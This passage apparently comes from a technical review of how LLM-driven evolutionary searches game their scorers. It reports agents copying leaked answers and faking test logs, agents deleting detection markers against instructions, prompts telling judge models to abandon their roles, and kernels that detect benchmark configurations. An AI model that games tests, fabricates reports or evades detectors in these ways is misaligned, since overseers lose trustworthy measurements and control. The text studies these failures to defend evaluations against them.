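Precise arithmetic does not help if the scorer computes the wrong formula. Wang and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve's published scorer for one inequality with the written problem, which asks to minimize the largest absolute value of a certain curve. The code instead took the absolute value of the curve's largest value, so a curve running from −3 to 1 would score 1 instead of 3. Under the written formula, neither AlphaEvolve's bound nor the earlier human record holds. Georgiev and colleagues list the two formulas as separate problems, with bounds of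 1.4688 for the written formula and 1.4557 for the one in the code. Comparing the scorer with a second one, written from the problem statement by someone who has not seen the first, would probably reveal an error like this before the search starts.

### Answers within the candidate's reach

The largest score inflation in Wahi's report came from leftover files. In early test runs, agents had tools for reading files and worked in folders that still held the results of earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Some agents found and copied the answers. The exploited runs passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis set. When Wahi removed the files and the file tools, the same agent passed 32 (68.1%). Repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most, so chance does not explain a drop of 15.

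The exploited runs also reported 100% on five smaller sets, where clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Across all six sets, the clean runs passed 88 of 127 cases, or 69%.

The clean runs took away tools that an agent could also use legitimately, so the difference between the exploited and clean runs doesn't reflect only the effect of leaked answers. On one set, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file and it kept trying. All four passed after Wahi began that part of the prompt with a clear instruction not to use file tools. A rerun that deleted the answers and kept the tools would measure the effect of the leak more accurately.

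Wahi discovered the copying through a faulty test case whose expected answer reported the full stop in a standard opening sentence as a serious violation. No sensible review would do this, but the exploited runs passed the case. Wahi now plants one such *canary case* in each set and starts an audit if a run gets a perfect score. Auditing every run that passes the canary would be safer, since an agent could copy that answer and still fail other cases. The canary should also stay out of the search score and the feedback to the proposer, or the search may favour agents that report full stops. Wahi acknowledges that the canary could still miss an exploit that copies only some answers.

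Isolation is more dependable. The isolated environment has to exclude the answer file, old results and temporary files. As the AIRA2 case showed, it also has to block internet access unless the task requires it.

The winning design should be rerun before anyone relies on it, using the same cases in a newly built environment with a fresh copy of the scorer and no files from the search. Comparing the results case by case will show which passes depended on the old environment. This test won't detect a fault in the scorer's own code, since the fresh copy contains it too.

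### Evidence that a candidate can edit

Sakana AI, which developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with a university laboratory, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some of the system's self-editing agents faked their use of tools. One agent wrote a log showing that its tests had passed, though it had never run them. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated the untested code as tested.

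The researchers used the system to look for a fix. They ran a search on a score that measured fabricated tool use, with special markers in the agents' output to help detect it. Many of the resulting agents fabricated less. Others removed the markers, although the instructions explicitly forbade this, and one got a perfect score. The company found the change by reading the record of edits that led to each agent.

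Two weaknesses in the design made this possible. The candidates could edit the code that produced the markers, and the detector apparently treated missing markers as a sign of good behaviour, which is the same mistake as filling in a 3 for a missing rating. If the program that runs the tools kept its own log outside the agent, edits to the agent wouldn't change that log, and the scorer could compare it with what the agent reported.

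Keeping the scorer separate is easier when it scores a finished object, such as a packing of circles. In ThetaEvolve, each program writes its solution to a file, and an evaluator that the program cannot change reads the file and computes the score. The program can influence its score only through the solution. Separation is harder with agents, because the scorer has to observe how they behave as well as what they produce.

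### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no computable score. A program can check that a chart file exists, but not whether the chart is clear. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, argue that a judging model can guide a search for these tasks if it answers narrow questions. Their system splits a request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. The judging model checks each requirement and writes comments, and the search score is the share of requirements met.

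They tested this on software development with four candidates and three rounds of evolution. When a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met, the best initial candidates satisfied 48.5% of requirements and the evolved ones 61.9%, compared with 39.9% for the best existing agent. Over the same rounds, the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. This is consistent with a drop from two tasks to one out of 55, so it means little, but there is no sign that evolution helped to finish whole tasks.

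The judging model's comments seem to help. On a chart-drawing benchmark, the average score was 59.9 with comments and 54.3 when the proposer saw only numbers. But on this benchmark and one of the other three, the final results are scores from the search itself, given by the judge that guided it. They could have risen because the candidates had adapted to that judge.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the judge's stability by adding noise to the charts and by making its answers more random. A correlation measure of its scores was about 0.9 in both tests, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is evidence that the scores are repeatable. However, a judge that always overrated a certain phrase would also pass both tests, and its consistency would make the phrase easier for a search to exploit.

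Wahi reports a search that exploited its scorer. A judging model compared an agent's explanations of contract problems with reference explanations and gave particular terms a lot of weight. The search wrapped every explanation in standard wording full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding the problems.

A logic puzzle from Georgiev and colleagues shows how an unreliable judge can push a search towards exploits. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards, who lied or told the truth by different rules, and then had to choose one of three doors. The best prize was $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and each program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Within minutes, the search found questions that would win $110 every time if the guards answered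 correctly. Those questions averaged $83 because the models could not follow them, and rewording them raised the average to $94. The search then turned to questions that told the guards to abandon their roles, and one of these reached the full $110. Because the guards' errors had lowered the score of a correct solution, manipulating the guards was the most effective way to recover the lost points.

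In a related game, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a language model that had access to it. The search found ways to phrase questions that made the model reveal the function. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model's answers were still often wrong.

Better instructions for the judge may not solve the problem. Wahi refined the code-rating model's rubric over four rounds, but the model's exact agreement with the reference ratings stayed between 23 and 25 of 54 repositories. Agreement rose to 28 when the model was asked for its explanation before the score. Wahi treats this as evidence that fixed constraints work better than advice, but a gain of three to five repositories in single runs could easily be chance, and a model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the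 54. The change is still worth making because it takes no extra work.

Splitting a task into narrow requirements is still useful, partly because it shows how many of them don't need a judging model. For example, code can check whether a chart has a title. For the rest, the user needs a second measure that the search does not optimise. Wahi could tell that the jump to 80% did not reflect a real improvement because the agent's precision in finding problems had not changed. If no such measure exists, people can rate a sample of outputs from early and late in the search without knowing which is which. Using a different judging model for the final test costs less, but it may favour the same phrases as the original.

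### Inspecting candidates before they become parents

In Vesper, a search framework by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads each candidate's code after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Candidates flagged as exploits cannot become parents. The second agent always used the cheaper of two models, even when the more expensive one wrote the candidates. Every condition had two runs of 40 million tokens each on the 26-circle problem.

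| Model writing candidates | Inspection | Candidates per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

*Runs without access to a database of earlier attempts. For runs without inspection, the best score excludes anything above 3.*

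The paper's text says that inspection improved results with the stronger model, but its table shows a tie. When agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, runs with inspection scored slightly worse than runs without it (2.63110 against 2.63599), and the inspector flagged 16.6% of candidates. Inspection used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

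This doesn't show that exploits are harmless. Several systems have reached about 2.636 on this problem, so a better-protected search had little room to do better. The uninspected runs may have found their good packings before an exploit took over, or on islands it had not reached. A harder problem would better test how much damage exploits do.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that stronger models exploit scorers more often. Their results fit this conclusion, since the weaker model's uninspected runs produced no impossible scores, but they come from two models and one task. They did not measure how many flagged candidates were genuine or how many exploits the inspector missed. The misses matter more because one exploit is enough to take over the archive. If a run produces 26 exploits and the inspector has a 10% chance of missing each one, at least one will get through about 94% of the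 time.

A user can measure the inspector's miss rate by planting known exploits among the candidates. If the inspector catches all 29 of 29 varied exploits, the user can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of similar ones. Reading a sample of flagged candidates gives the rate of false alarms. Some cases will remain hard to classify, such as code that performs the tested task but is tuned to the tested configurations.

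A simple range check would have stopped the worst exploits. The 26 circles have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Rejecting anything higher would keep a score of ten billion out of the archive. The check would not catch an exploit that scored 2.64, so an inspector is still needed.

Wahi's system also has a model review each proposed change, but simple coded checks run first and the reviewer cannot overrule them. These checks limit the size of an edit, reject added text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format is unchanged. Wahi reports 13 rejections and reversals in about fifty rounds, which is weaker evidence for these checks than it seems. Six were changes that the reviewer approved but that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two more broke a limit that was stricter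 in the code than in the proposer's instructions. Another was the empty rubric, which, according to the main text, only a person caught. Of the remaining four, three were edits that told agents to use forbidden tools and one was a run that passed a canary case.

The six reversals suggest that a reviewer's approval is a poor predictor of how well a change will work. The reviewer should look for exploits and leave measuring performance to the scorer.

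### Repairing a search after an exploit

When a candidate reveals an exploit, its ancestors and descendants may contain the same trick, so deleting that candidate is not enough. A record of each candidate's parents and edits, like the one that helped Sakana AI, lets the user find where the exploit first appeared. After repairing the scorer, the user should rescore the whole archive, because scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable. The search can keep any descendants that still score well. Any summaries or examples that the proposer sees also need checking for the exploit, or the proposer may reintroduce it. If few genuine candidates survive, restarting from an archive saved before the exploit appeared will probably be quicker than continuing.

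## Held-out tests that candidates cannot be tuned to

Even in a sealed environment with a faultless scorer, a candidate may work well only on the kinds of cases used in the search. New cases of the same kinds won't reveal this. If the search and test sets are drawn from the same source, and that source contains only Python projects, an agent that can repair only Python will do well on both. A held-out test therefore needs some cases that differ from the search cases in ways that matter in use, and that candidates could not have been tuned to.

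Gallego studied the problem with GPU kernels, small programs that a graphics processor runs on many pieces of data at once. A kernel can read the settings of the job it is running, such as grid size, and use different code for different settings. *Fingerprinting* means using different code when the settings match those used in the evaluation.

### Twenty-two tasks and one hidden configuration each

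The tasks form two suites, both in Metal, Apple's language for programming its graphics chips. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten scientific tasks, such as simulating waves and magnets. Metal-ZK adds twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks in a (1+1) loop, usually for 10 to 15 rounds, and 65 of the 66 possible runs finished.

Each run started from a working seed kernel. The scorer ran every new kernel on three configurations and computed

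*score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3) × c*,

where each *f* is the kernel's speed on one configuration, as a share of the fastest the hardware could sustain, and *c* is 1 if all the results are correct and 0 otherwise. The model saw the speed and correctness for each configuration. A fourth configuration played no part until the run had ended, when Gallego scored the final kernel on it. Most of these held-out configurations changed a size or a setting, and one changed the distribution of the input data. The instructions required kernels to work with whatever settings they received at run time.

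A run counted as a win if its final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed during the search. Of the 53 wins, 16 (30%) did not transfer, meaning the kernel missed that threshold or gave wrong results on the held-out configuration. Ten of the 16 were slower than the seed, four ran at about the seed's speed, and two gave wrong results. If the wins were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 20% to 44%.

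### Why the gains disappeared

| Cause | Wins | Example | Speed in the search | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only the measured branch | 9 | Proof step, Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong on unmeasured inputs | 2 | Random sampler, Opus | 10.6 | Wrong results |
| Fitted the statistics of the test data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room to improve | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus | 1.26 | 1.00 |

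*Speeds are multiples of the seed kernel's speed.*

The proof step combines *d* tables of numbers, and *d* was 2 in every search configuration. Opus wrote a fast path for *d* = 2 and left a general loop for everything else. The held-out configuration had *d* = 3, so the code ran the loop, whose speed the search had never measured. GPT-5.5 did the same with Fourier transforms, writing fast routines for lengths 32, 64 and 128 and a slow textbook formula for all others. At the held-out length of 256, the formula needs about 32 times as much arithmetic as the seed's method. The kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the seed in the search and 0.23 times as fast on the held-out configuration.

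The sampler draws random points in 8, 16 or 32 dimensions. Opus wrote a separate version for each and used the 32-dimensional version for any other number of dimensions. With 24 dimensions, that version processed 32 entries when there were only 24, and the spread of its samples was badly wrong.

In the bucket task, a kernel adds each point to one of many running totals. The search data spread the points evenly across buckets, but in the held-out data one bucket received about 38% of them. Gemini had assigned each bucket to a single worker, so one worker did much of the work. Opus used a different design that also relied on an even spread, and its speed fell from 8.36 to 1.18. A result of 1.18 still counts as a successful transfer because it is above 1.05, so the 30% figure leaves out some large losses.

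The wave kernel was sound, but at the held-out size both it and the seed already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, which left little room to improve on the seed.

One of the nine tuned kernels contains no branch on a configuration. In this kernel, which performs a type of multiplication used in cryptography, Opus rewrote a shared routine to use small lookup tables. The search configurations needed three copies of the routine per thread, but the held-out one needed fifteen, so the tables no longer fitted in the chip's fastest memory and the speed fell from 2.10 to 0.34. Gallego counts this as fingerprinting because the behaviour depends on the configuration, but a second grader classed it as a fit to the test statistics. Either way, nobody could have found the problem by searching the code for suspicious conditions.

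### When the task description gives the test away

Four more wins passed the held-out test, but three of the Metal-ZK task descriptions had mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration to the models. One said the test would use the SHAKE128 hash function, and Gemini wrote a branch for exactly those settings. The kernel ran at 15.7 times the seed's speed on the held-out test, but that result doesn't show how it would perform on a setting that the description didn't disclose.

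Gallego then ran the three tasks again with each model, once with the original description and once without the disclosure. With the disclosure, four of the nine winning kernels had a branch for the held-out configuration. Without it, none of those four combinations of task and model produced one. However, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for a held-out hash width of 32 bytes that was not in the redacted text, probably because 32 bytes is the standard size in a published signature scheme.

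The disclosure had less effect on the results. Seven of nine kernels passed with it and eight without it. Three of the four combinations that lost their special branch still passed easily. The fourth, GPT-5.5 on the Kyber task, fell from 2.31 to 0.68, which Gallego takes as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure. But the other two models failed the same task with the disclosure and passed without it. With one run per combination, ordinary variation between runs could explain all three changes. The experiment is good evidence that models write code for a test they know about, but it can't show how much this raises the pass rate.

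### How the geometric mean promoted a slower kernel

The score encouraged some of the overfitting. On the Ising model, a simulation of magnets, Opus produced a kernel that ran at 0.96 times the seed's speed on the two larger search grids. Its score was still 1.13 times the seed's, which implies that it ran at about 1.57 times the seed's speed on the smallest grid, since (1.57 × 0.96 × 0.96)^(1/3) ≈ 1.13.

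The grids have 256, 1,024 and 2,048 points on a side, so the smallest holds just over 1% of all the points. If running time is proportional to the number of points, the promoted kernel would take nearly 4% longer than the seed to run all three grids once. The Metal-Sci paper recommended the geometric mean because it discourages overfitting to one kind of case. The geometric mean does penalise a kernel that is very slow on one size, but here its equal weighting of small and large jobs encouraged that overfitting. A score based on total running time would have rejected this kernel, and so would a gate that allowed no configuration to get slower.

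### What "without an attacker" establishes

Gallego describes the result as gaming without an attacker. Nobody told the models to exploit the test, and the loop was a simple hill-climber, so a team can get a fingerprinted winner from an ordinary search.

The models did know about the benchmark, since the prompt gave them the scoring formula and the feedback listed the measured configurations. Opus described its *d* = 2 path as "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified a branch in one of its kernels by saying that "the benchmark sizes are already known". But Opus never mentioned the held-out mode in its reasoning about the lookup tables. Some of the tailoring was therefore a deliberate response to the stated objective, and some was a side effect of measuring only certain cases.

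Gallego also concludes that selection pressure alone produces the gaming, but the experiment can't establish this because it has no comparison with kernels that the same models wrote in one attempt, without promotion or feedback. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *KernelBench-Verified*. They asked seven models for kernels in a single reply and kept the fastest correct one of five. One problem was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the exact dimensions of the test input and, if they matched, returned the input unchanged. It appeared to run 374 times as fast as the standard version. Models can therefore write kernels that detect a test when given only the prompt, and a search may mostly preserve and refine what they already tend to write.

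In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to reach an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 kernel tasks. The average fell to 1.49 once they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws.

### Choosing what to hold out

The most important of the six rules Gallego draws from the audit concerns the *axis*, the property that differs between the search cases and the held-out ones. Its held-out value should be undisclosed and impossible to guess from a short list. Kyber's modulus, a number that defines its arithmetic, comes from a handful of published standards, so a kernel can have a branch for each. But a grid size can be almost any whole number. If a test draws the size from 100,000 equally likely values and a kernel has special code for 20 of them, the chance that the test hits one is 1 in 5,000.

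Gallego also proves a limit for a whole evaluation. If candidates can single out at most *L* values, the likeliest value has probability *μ*, and special code can change a result by at most *σ*, then on *N* cases the average inflation is at most

*2σL√(μ/N)*.

With 20 named values, 100,000 possible sizes and 400 cases, this is less than 1% of *σ*. When the axis has only a few values, inflation can instead grow at the √(*k*/*N*) rate described earlier.

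The limit applies only to code that names individual values. A condition such as "larger than 1,000" covers thousands of values, and in Gallego's simulation, grouping values into ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming them individually. The limit also doesn't stop a design from fitting the statistics of the data, as in the bucket task, which is a reason to hold out a different data distribution as well as unusual settings.

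Round numbers make poor held-out values, even when there are many values to choose from. On the sampling task, GPT-5.5 wrote special versions of its kernel for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions, and 24 happened to be the held-out value. It also wrote a general version, so the kernel would probably have been correct at 23, but its excellent speed at 24 doesn't show how fast it would be at 23. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found a similar reliance on familiar numbers. When models wrote matrix-multiplication kernels for a range of input sizes, three settings accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, regardless of size. Gallego says testing at grid sizes 192 and 1,536 caught two fingerprinted kernels because neither size is a power of two.

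Another rule is to search the task description for anything that reveals the held-out test. All three descriptions that revealed something about the test led at least one model to write code for it, which is strong support for a precaution that takes so little effort.

Some specialisation is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues keep the input dimensions fixed in their hidden tests, because fast kernels depend on knowing them, and change the values instead, for example by reversing every sign. This exposes the ReLU shortcut. A correctness test with new dimensions would miss it, because the kernel falls back to proper code whenever the dimensions differ. Whether to hold out dimensions depends on how the design will be used. A firm that will only ever run one grid size is unaffected if the kernel is slow on others, but Gallego specified general kernels in the instructions.

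### What to measure and what to report

The held-out test should measure the full score, not just correctness. Eight of the nine kernels tuned only in a measured branch gave correct results on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the seed. A test of correctness alone could also pass a kernel in Zhang and colleagues' study that multiplies a long row of numbers and stops once the running product reaches zero, which happens quickly with their usual test data. They count it as a hack, although its answers are right for any ordinary finite numbers. Its speed may not carry over to the changed data in their hidden tests, but those tests don't time it.

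Gallego recommends searching the winner's code for conditions that mention configuration values, since this takes seconds and finds the explicit branches. This check would miss the lookup tables and the error in the second kernel that gave wrong results. In that kernel, Gemini had mistyped one constant by 5 parts in about nine billion, in code that the design search never ran. Only running the candidate on unfamiliar cases reveals faults like these.

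The evidence that contract language does not help is weaker. The instructions for the proof step banned fixing the settings in advance, and Opus complied by reading *d* at run time and branching on it. This shows that a model can follow a narrow rule while defeating its purpose. But no prompt in the study told the models not to favour the measured configurations, so the effect of a plain request is unknown. Such a request is easy to add, though it can't replace a held-out test.

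The last rule is to report how many wins failed and why each one did. Two of the 16 failures had no room to improve, and some of the passes depended on leaked information, so the failure rate alone could mislead in either direction. Assigning causes takes judgement, so agreement between graders matters. A language model graded the cases, and a second model that could not see those grades agreed on 15 of 21 cases, or 18 when the only question was whether the win was gamed or benign.

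### How far the evidence goes

This is one author's study on one type of chip, with one run for most combinations and one held-out configuration per task. Hardware alone can change the result. *KernelBenchX* (2026) timed the same kernels on several graphics processors. The best speedup was typically about twice the worst, and in one case it was 21 times the worst. A firm that will deploy on several machines should keep one of them out of the search for testing.

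The threshold of 1.05 is also low given the noise in some measurements. On Metal-Sci's heat-equation task, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 beat the seed, so the final kernel in both runs was the seed. It still measured 0.86 and 0.82 times the seed's speed in the held-out comparison. Noise of that size could account for the small slowdowns on the magnet and fluid tasks, which supply most of the evidence on unusual grid sizes. The code contains the branches, but the harm they did is uncertain. Repeated measurements on three of the cryptographic tasks varied by less than 1%, so those results are more reliable.

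A single held-out configuration also makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure. The test for the proof step changed both *d* and the type of arithmetic. When Gallego repeated the run, Opus wrote a kernel with no branch on *d*, and its held-out speed was again 0.89. The new kernel had a fast multiplication routine for the type of arithmetic used in the search and a slow one for the other type. The arithmetic may therefore explain much of the original slowdown too. Several held-out tests that each changed one property would have separated the two causes.

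### Applying the rules to a customer-service agent

Suppose a firm has evolved the customer-service agent from the earlier sections and wants to know whether its gain in accuracy will hold up.

The firm first lists what varies between customers, such as language, product, message length, purchase date, price, refund policy and the mix of complaints and simple questions. There are few languages and product lines, so the firm puts all of them in the search set and requires good results on each. Dates, prices and policy details have far more possible values, so these are better to hold out. The proposer may know that refund limits vary, since the agent has to handle that, but not which limits the test uses.

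The firm then writes a generator for each held-out property and changes one property at a time. If the search cases all had a 30-day refund limit, one test uses limits drawn from 11 to 97 days. Another keeps the familiar wording and the 30-day limit but moves the purchase date, so that the right answer changes from yes to no. This serves the same purpose as reversing the signs in the ReLU test, because an agent that recognises the request and always approves it will fail. Before the run, the firm searches the prompts, tool descriptions, code comments and file names for anything that describes these tests.

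After the search, it scores the starting agent and the winner on 400 cases of each kind, in the same session. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Held-out cases | Starting agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the search | 60% | 70% |
| Refund limits from 11 to 97 days | 60% | 52% |
| Familiar requests that now deserve a refusal | 58% | 45% |
| Mostly complaints | 48% | 49% |
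| Questions about opening hours | 98% | 98% |

If the two agents get different results on 20% of cases, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the drops of 8 and 13 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The firm might find that the winner's prompt contains the sentence "refunds are available for 30 days" and an instruction to approve refunds quickly. The gain is 10 points on the usual mix but only 1 on complaints, which suggests that the search improved the agent mainly on simple questions. The result for opening hours is not concerning, because the starting agent had almost no room to improve there. The firm should make the same comparison for economy and safety, since an agent could keep its accuracy on unfamiliar policies by using five times as many tokens.

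If the firm edits the agent in response to these results, it will need new held-out cases. It can draw new dates and limits from the same generators, but it now knows which properties the tests check, so it should also add a property it has not tested before.

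## Checking whether the gain survives on new tasks and needed the search

A winning design can pass its held-out tests even if the search contributed little to its gain. The same language model might have written an equally good design if asked a thousand times without feedback. Adjusting a few numbers in the starting design might also have produced the same gain. Both methods are simpler than a search and usually use fewer resources.

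An audit should first test the winning design on new tasks, because if the gain disappears there, nothing is left to explain. If the gain remains, the auditor next compares the design with what the same budget can produce without a search. The auditor then repeats the measurements to rule out noise, and finally tries to find out which edits produced the gain.

### Fresh tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Wang of ThetaEvolve) ran this test on searches over agent harnesses in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a damaged database or building a compiler. The starting harness gave the model only a command line. In each of five rounds, a language model studied the latest attempts and edited the harness. The team used 45 tasks for the search,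 10 to select the best harness and 34 to test it.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

*Success on the 34 test tasks, averaged over two runs.*

The average gain is 0.0 points. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help Opus, which then scored 63.0%.

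Wang and colleagues conclude that these searches are prone to severe overfitting, but their results support a weaker claim. When they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, the evolved harnesses raised single-attempt success only from 67.6% to 69.7%. This leaves very little gain to lose on new tasks, and it is at least as likely that the search never found a real improvement as that it overfit. The edits they describe also look fairly general, such as telling the agent to copy fragile files before changing them or warning it when it is running out of turns.

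A test on 34 tasks can't reliably detect a gain of a few points. Suppose the two harnesses get different results on 20% of attempts. Over two runs, the difference for one model has a standard error of √(0.20/68), or 5.4 points. Averaging three models reduces this to about 3.1 points if their results are independent, but all three attempted the same tasks, so the error may be larger. The flat result is therefore compatible with a true average gain of up to about 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain in one model would require about 1,700 test tasks with one attempt each.

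A larger test had a more favourable result. *HarnessCompass* (2026) took a harness that a search had evolved with GPT-5.4, froze it, and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model was new as well as the held-out tasks. Success rose from 70.2% to 73.6% on the held-out tasks and from 68.0% to 76.0% on the search tasks. These percentages are consistent with 450 held-out tasks and 50 search tasks. If those counts are right, the held-out gain is 15 tasks, which is a little under two standard errors if the two harnesses' results differ on 15% of tasks. That is decent evidence of a real gain, but the gain is less than half the size of the one on the search tasks.

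For programs, the best evidence comes from the contest searches mentioned earlier, which are part of the EvoTrace dataset. EvoTrace contains 121 runs of four search frameworks on six mathematical construction tasks and ten programming contest tasks. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of the contest runs on private test cases, they found that EvoX had overfitted on 3 of 8 problems, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9, ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6 and GEPA on 1 of 7.

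The researchers found that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of framework, so these counts don't show which framework is safest. ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on the problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606, but on another it gained 2,194 while OpenEvolve's rating did not change. Each of these results comes from one run. On a third problem, ShinkaEvolve was the only framework that improved, and the other three lost between 45 and 489 points. A team with a new problem should therefore rescore its own winner, whatever the framework's record on other problems.

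Testing a harness on one benchmark doesn't show whether it works on others. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixed tasks from five benchmarks in every training batch, so that an edit had to work for all of them. It then tested the resulting harness on held-out tasks from those five benchmarks and on five other benchmarks. For a harness meant for general use, this is a better design than splitting a single benchmark into training and test tasks.

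### What five attempts buy without a search

A gain on the search tasks can also come simply from trying each task several times. Wang and colleagues tested for this by giving four methods five attempts at each of the 89 tasks:

- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and keeps one.
- *Sequential refinement* also keeps the starting harness, but shows the model its previous attempt each time.
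- *Harness evolution* edits one harness that all tasks share.
- *Harness scaling* edits a separate harness for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the methods had no access to the benchmark's unit tests, which check whether a task is done, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other version, each method could run the tests after every attempt.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, main measure | With tests, solved at least once in five |
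|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

*Averages over three models.*

Harness evolution's 69.7% and parallel sampling's 82.0% aren't directly comparable, because the first is the success rate of a single attempt, while the second counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes the tests. In the last column, where both methods get five attempts, parallel sampling leads by 3 points. Nearly all of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution is slightly ahead.

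The column without tests better reflects ordinary use, where nobody has a test that recognises the right answer. Parallel sampling leads there too, by 4.9 points, and harness evolution does no better than one attempt with the starting harness. Some of the difference is noise, since the starting harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one set of runs and 56.9% in the other with nothing changed.

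The order can change with a larger budget. With ten attempts and access to the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 94.4% of tasks at least once under harness scaling, 93.1% under sequential refinement and 88.7% under parallel sampling. The researchers treat the differences between searching and the simpler methods as run-to-run variation.

This budget also leaves out a possible advantage of a reusable design. Parallel sampling makes five attempts at every new task, whereas an evolved harness needs one. The search used 5 × 89 = 445 attempts, not counting the work of editing the harness. If the evolved harness performed as well on new tasks as five samples do, the two methods would have used the same total number of attempts after about 111 new tasks, since 445 + 111 is roughly 5 × 111. A firm with thousands of tasks a month could therefore justify a large search if the gain carried over to new tasks,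 but there was no measurable gain in this study.

The starting design is also a weak baseline if better designs already exist. *TransHarness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which search improved a simple harness, but the harness still trailed OpenCode, a mature coding agent, with the same model and tasks. Someone choosing between the two would care more about that comparison than about the gain over the starting design.

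### Counting the budget in tokens

When the search writes programs, the usual baseline is *independent sampling*, in which researchers ask the model for many programs from the task description alone, score them all and keep the best. They normally give both methods the same number of candidates. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this favours the search, because its candidates use more tokens. A search prompt contains the parent program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run.

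Researchers replayed 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks. Each run had 200 rounds, with GPT-5 mini writing the candidates. Each candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the framework and task, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On one task, one framework used 1.9 times as much computation as another for the same number of candidates. Comparing frameworks by number of model calls hardly helps, because the calls also get larger as the run goes on.

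For a run of 200 candidates at 27,000 tokens each, the budget is 5.4 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens per sample, the same money buys 1,080 samples instead of 200. Nobody has to redraw them for every budget. If a pool contains *N* samples with scores *s₁* ≤ *s₂* ≤ … ≤ *s_N*, the expected best of *n* drawn at random is

*Σ sᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)*, summed over *i* from *n* to *N*,

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each fraction is the chance that sample *i* is the best of the *n*.

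With the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of framework and task, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution led by 23% to 28% on the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible.

Correcting for token use reduced evolution's average lead only slightly, from 9% with equal numbers of candidates to 7% with equal tokens. Removing programs that exploited the scorer made a far larger difference. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program at first scored 5.06 times the best sample's score, but when Oved and colleagues reran it, they found that it had scheduled 3 of the 300 transactions. After they excluded such programs, the ratio at equal tokens was 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct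 programs all used the same exploit, which is the kind of takeover that rank-based selection would produce. For an auditor with time for only one check, rerunning the winning program is more useful than recounting its tokens.

Evolution may still be worthwhile despite these small margins. With Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, it beat sampling by an average of 30% across three of the tasks. On one of those tasks it led by 53% to 59%, though the two methods had been about level with GPT-5 mini. The researchers also regard their margins as lower bounds, because evolution was still improving at the largest budget they could compare, while sampling had nearly stopped. However, their method favours evolution in one respect, by letting it use the best number of parallel runs for each budget. Small percentages can also matter in some tasks, such as circle packing, where a 4% lead is very large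 because records differ by thousandths of a percent.

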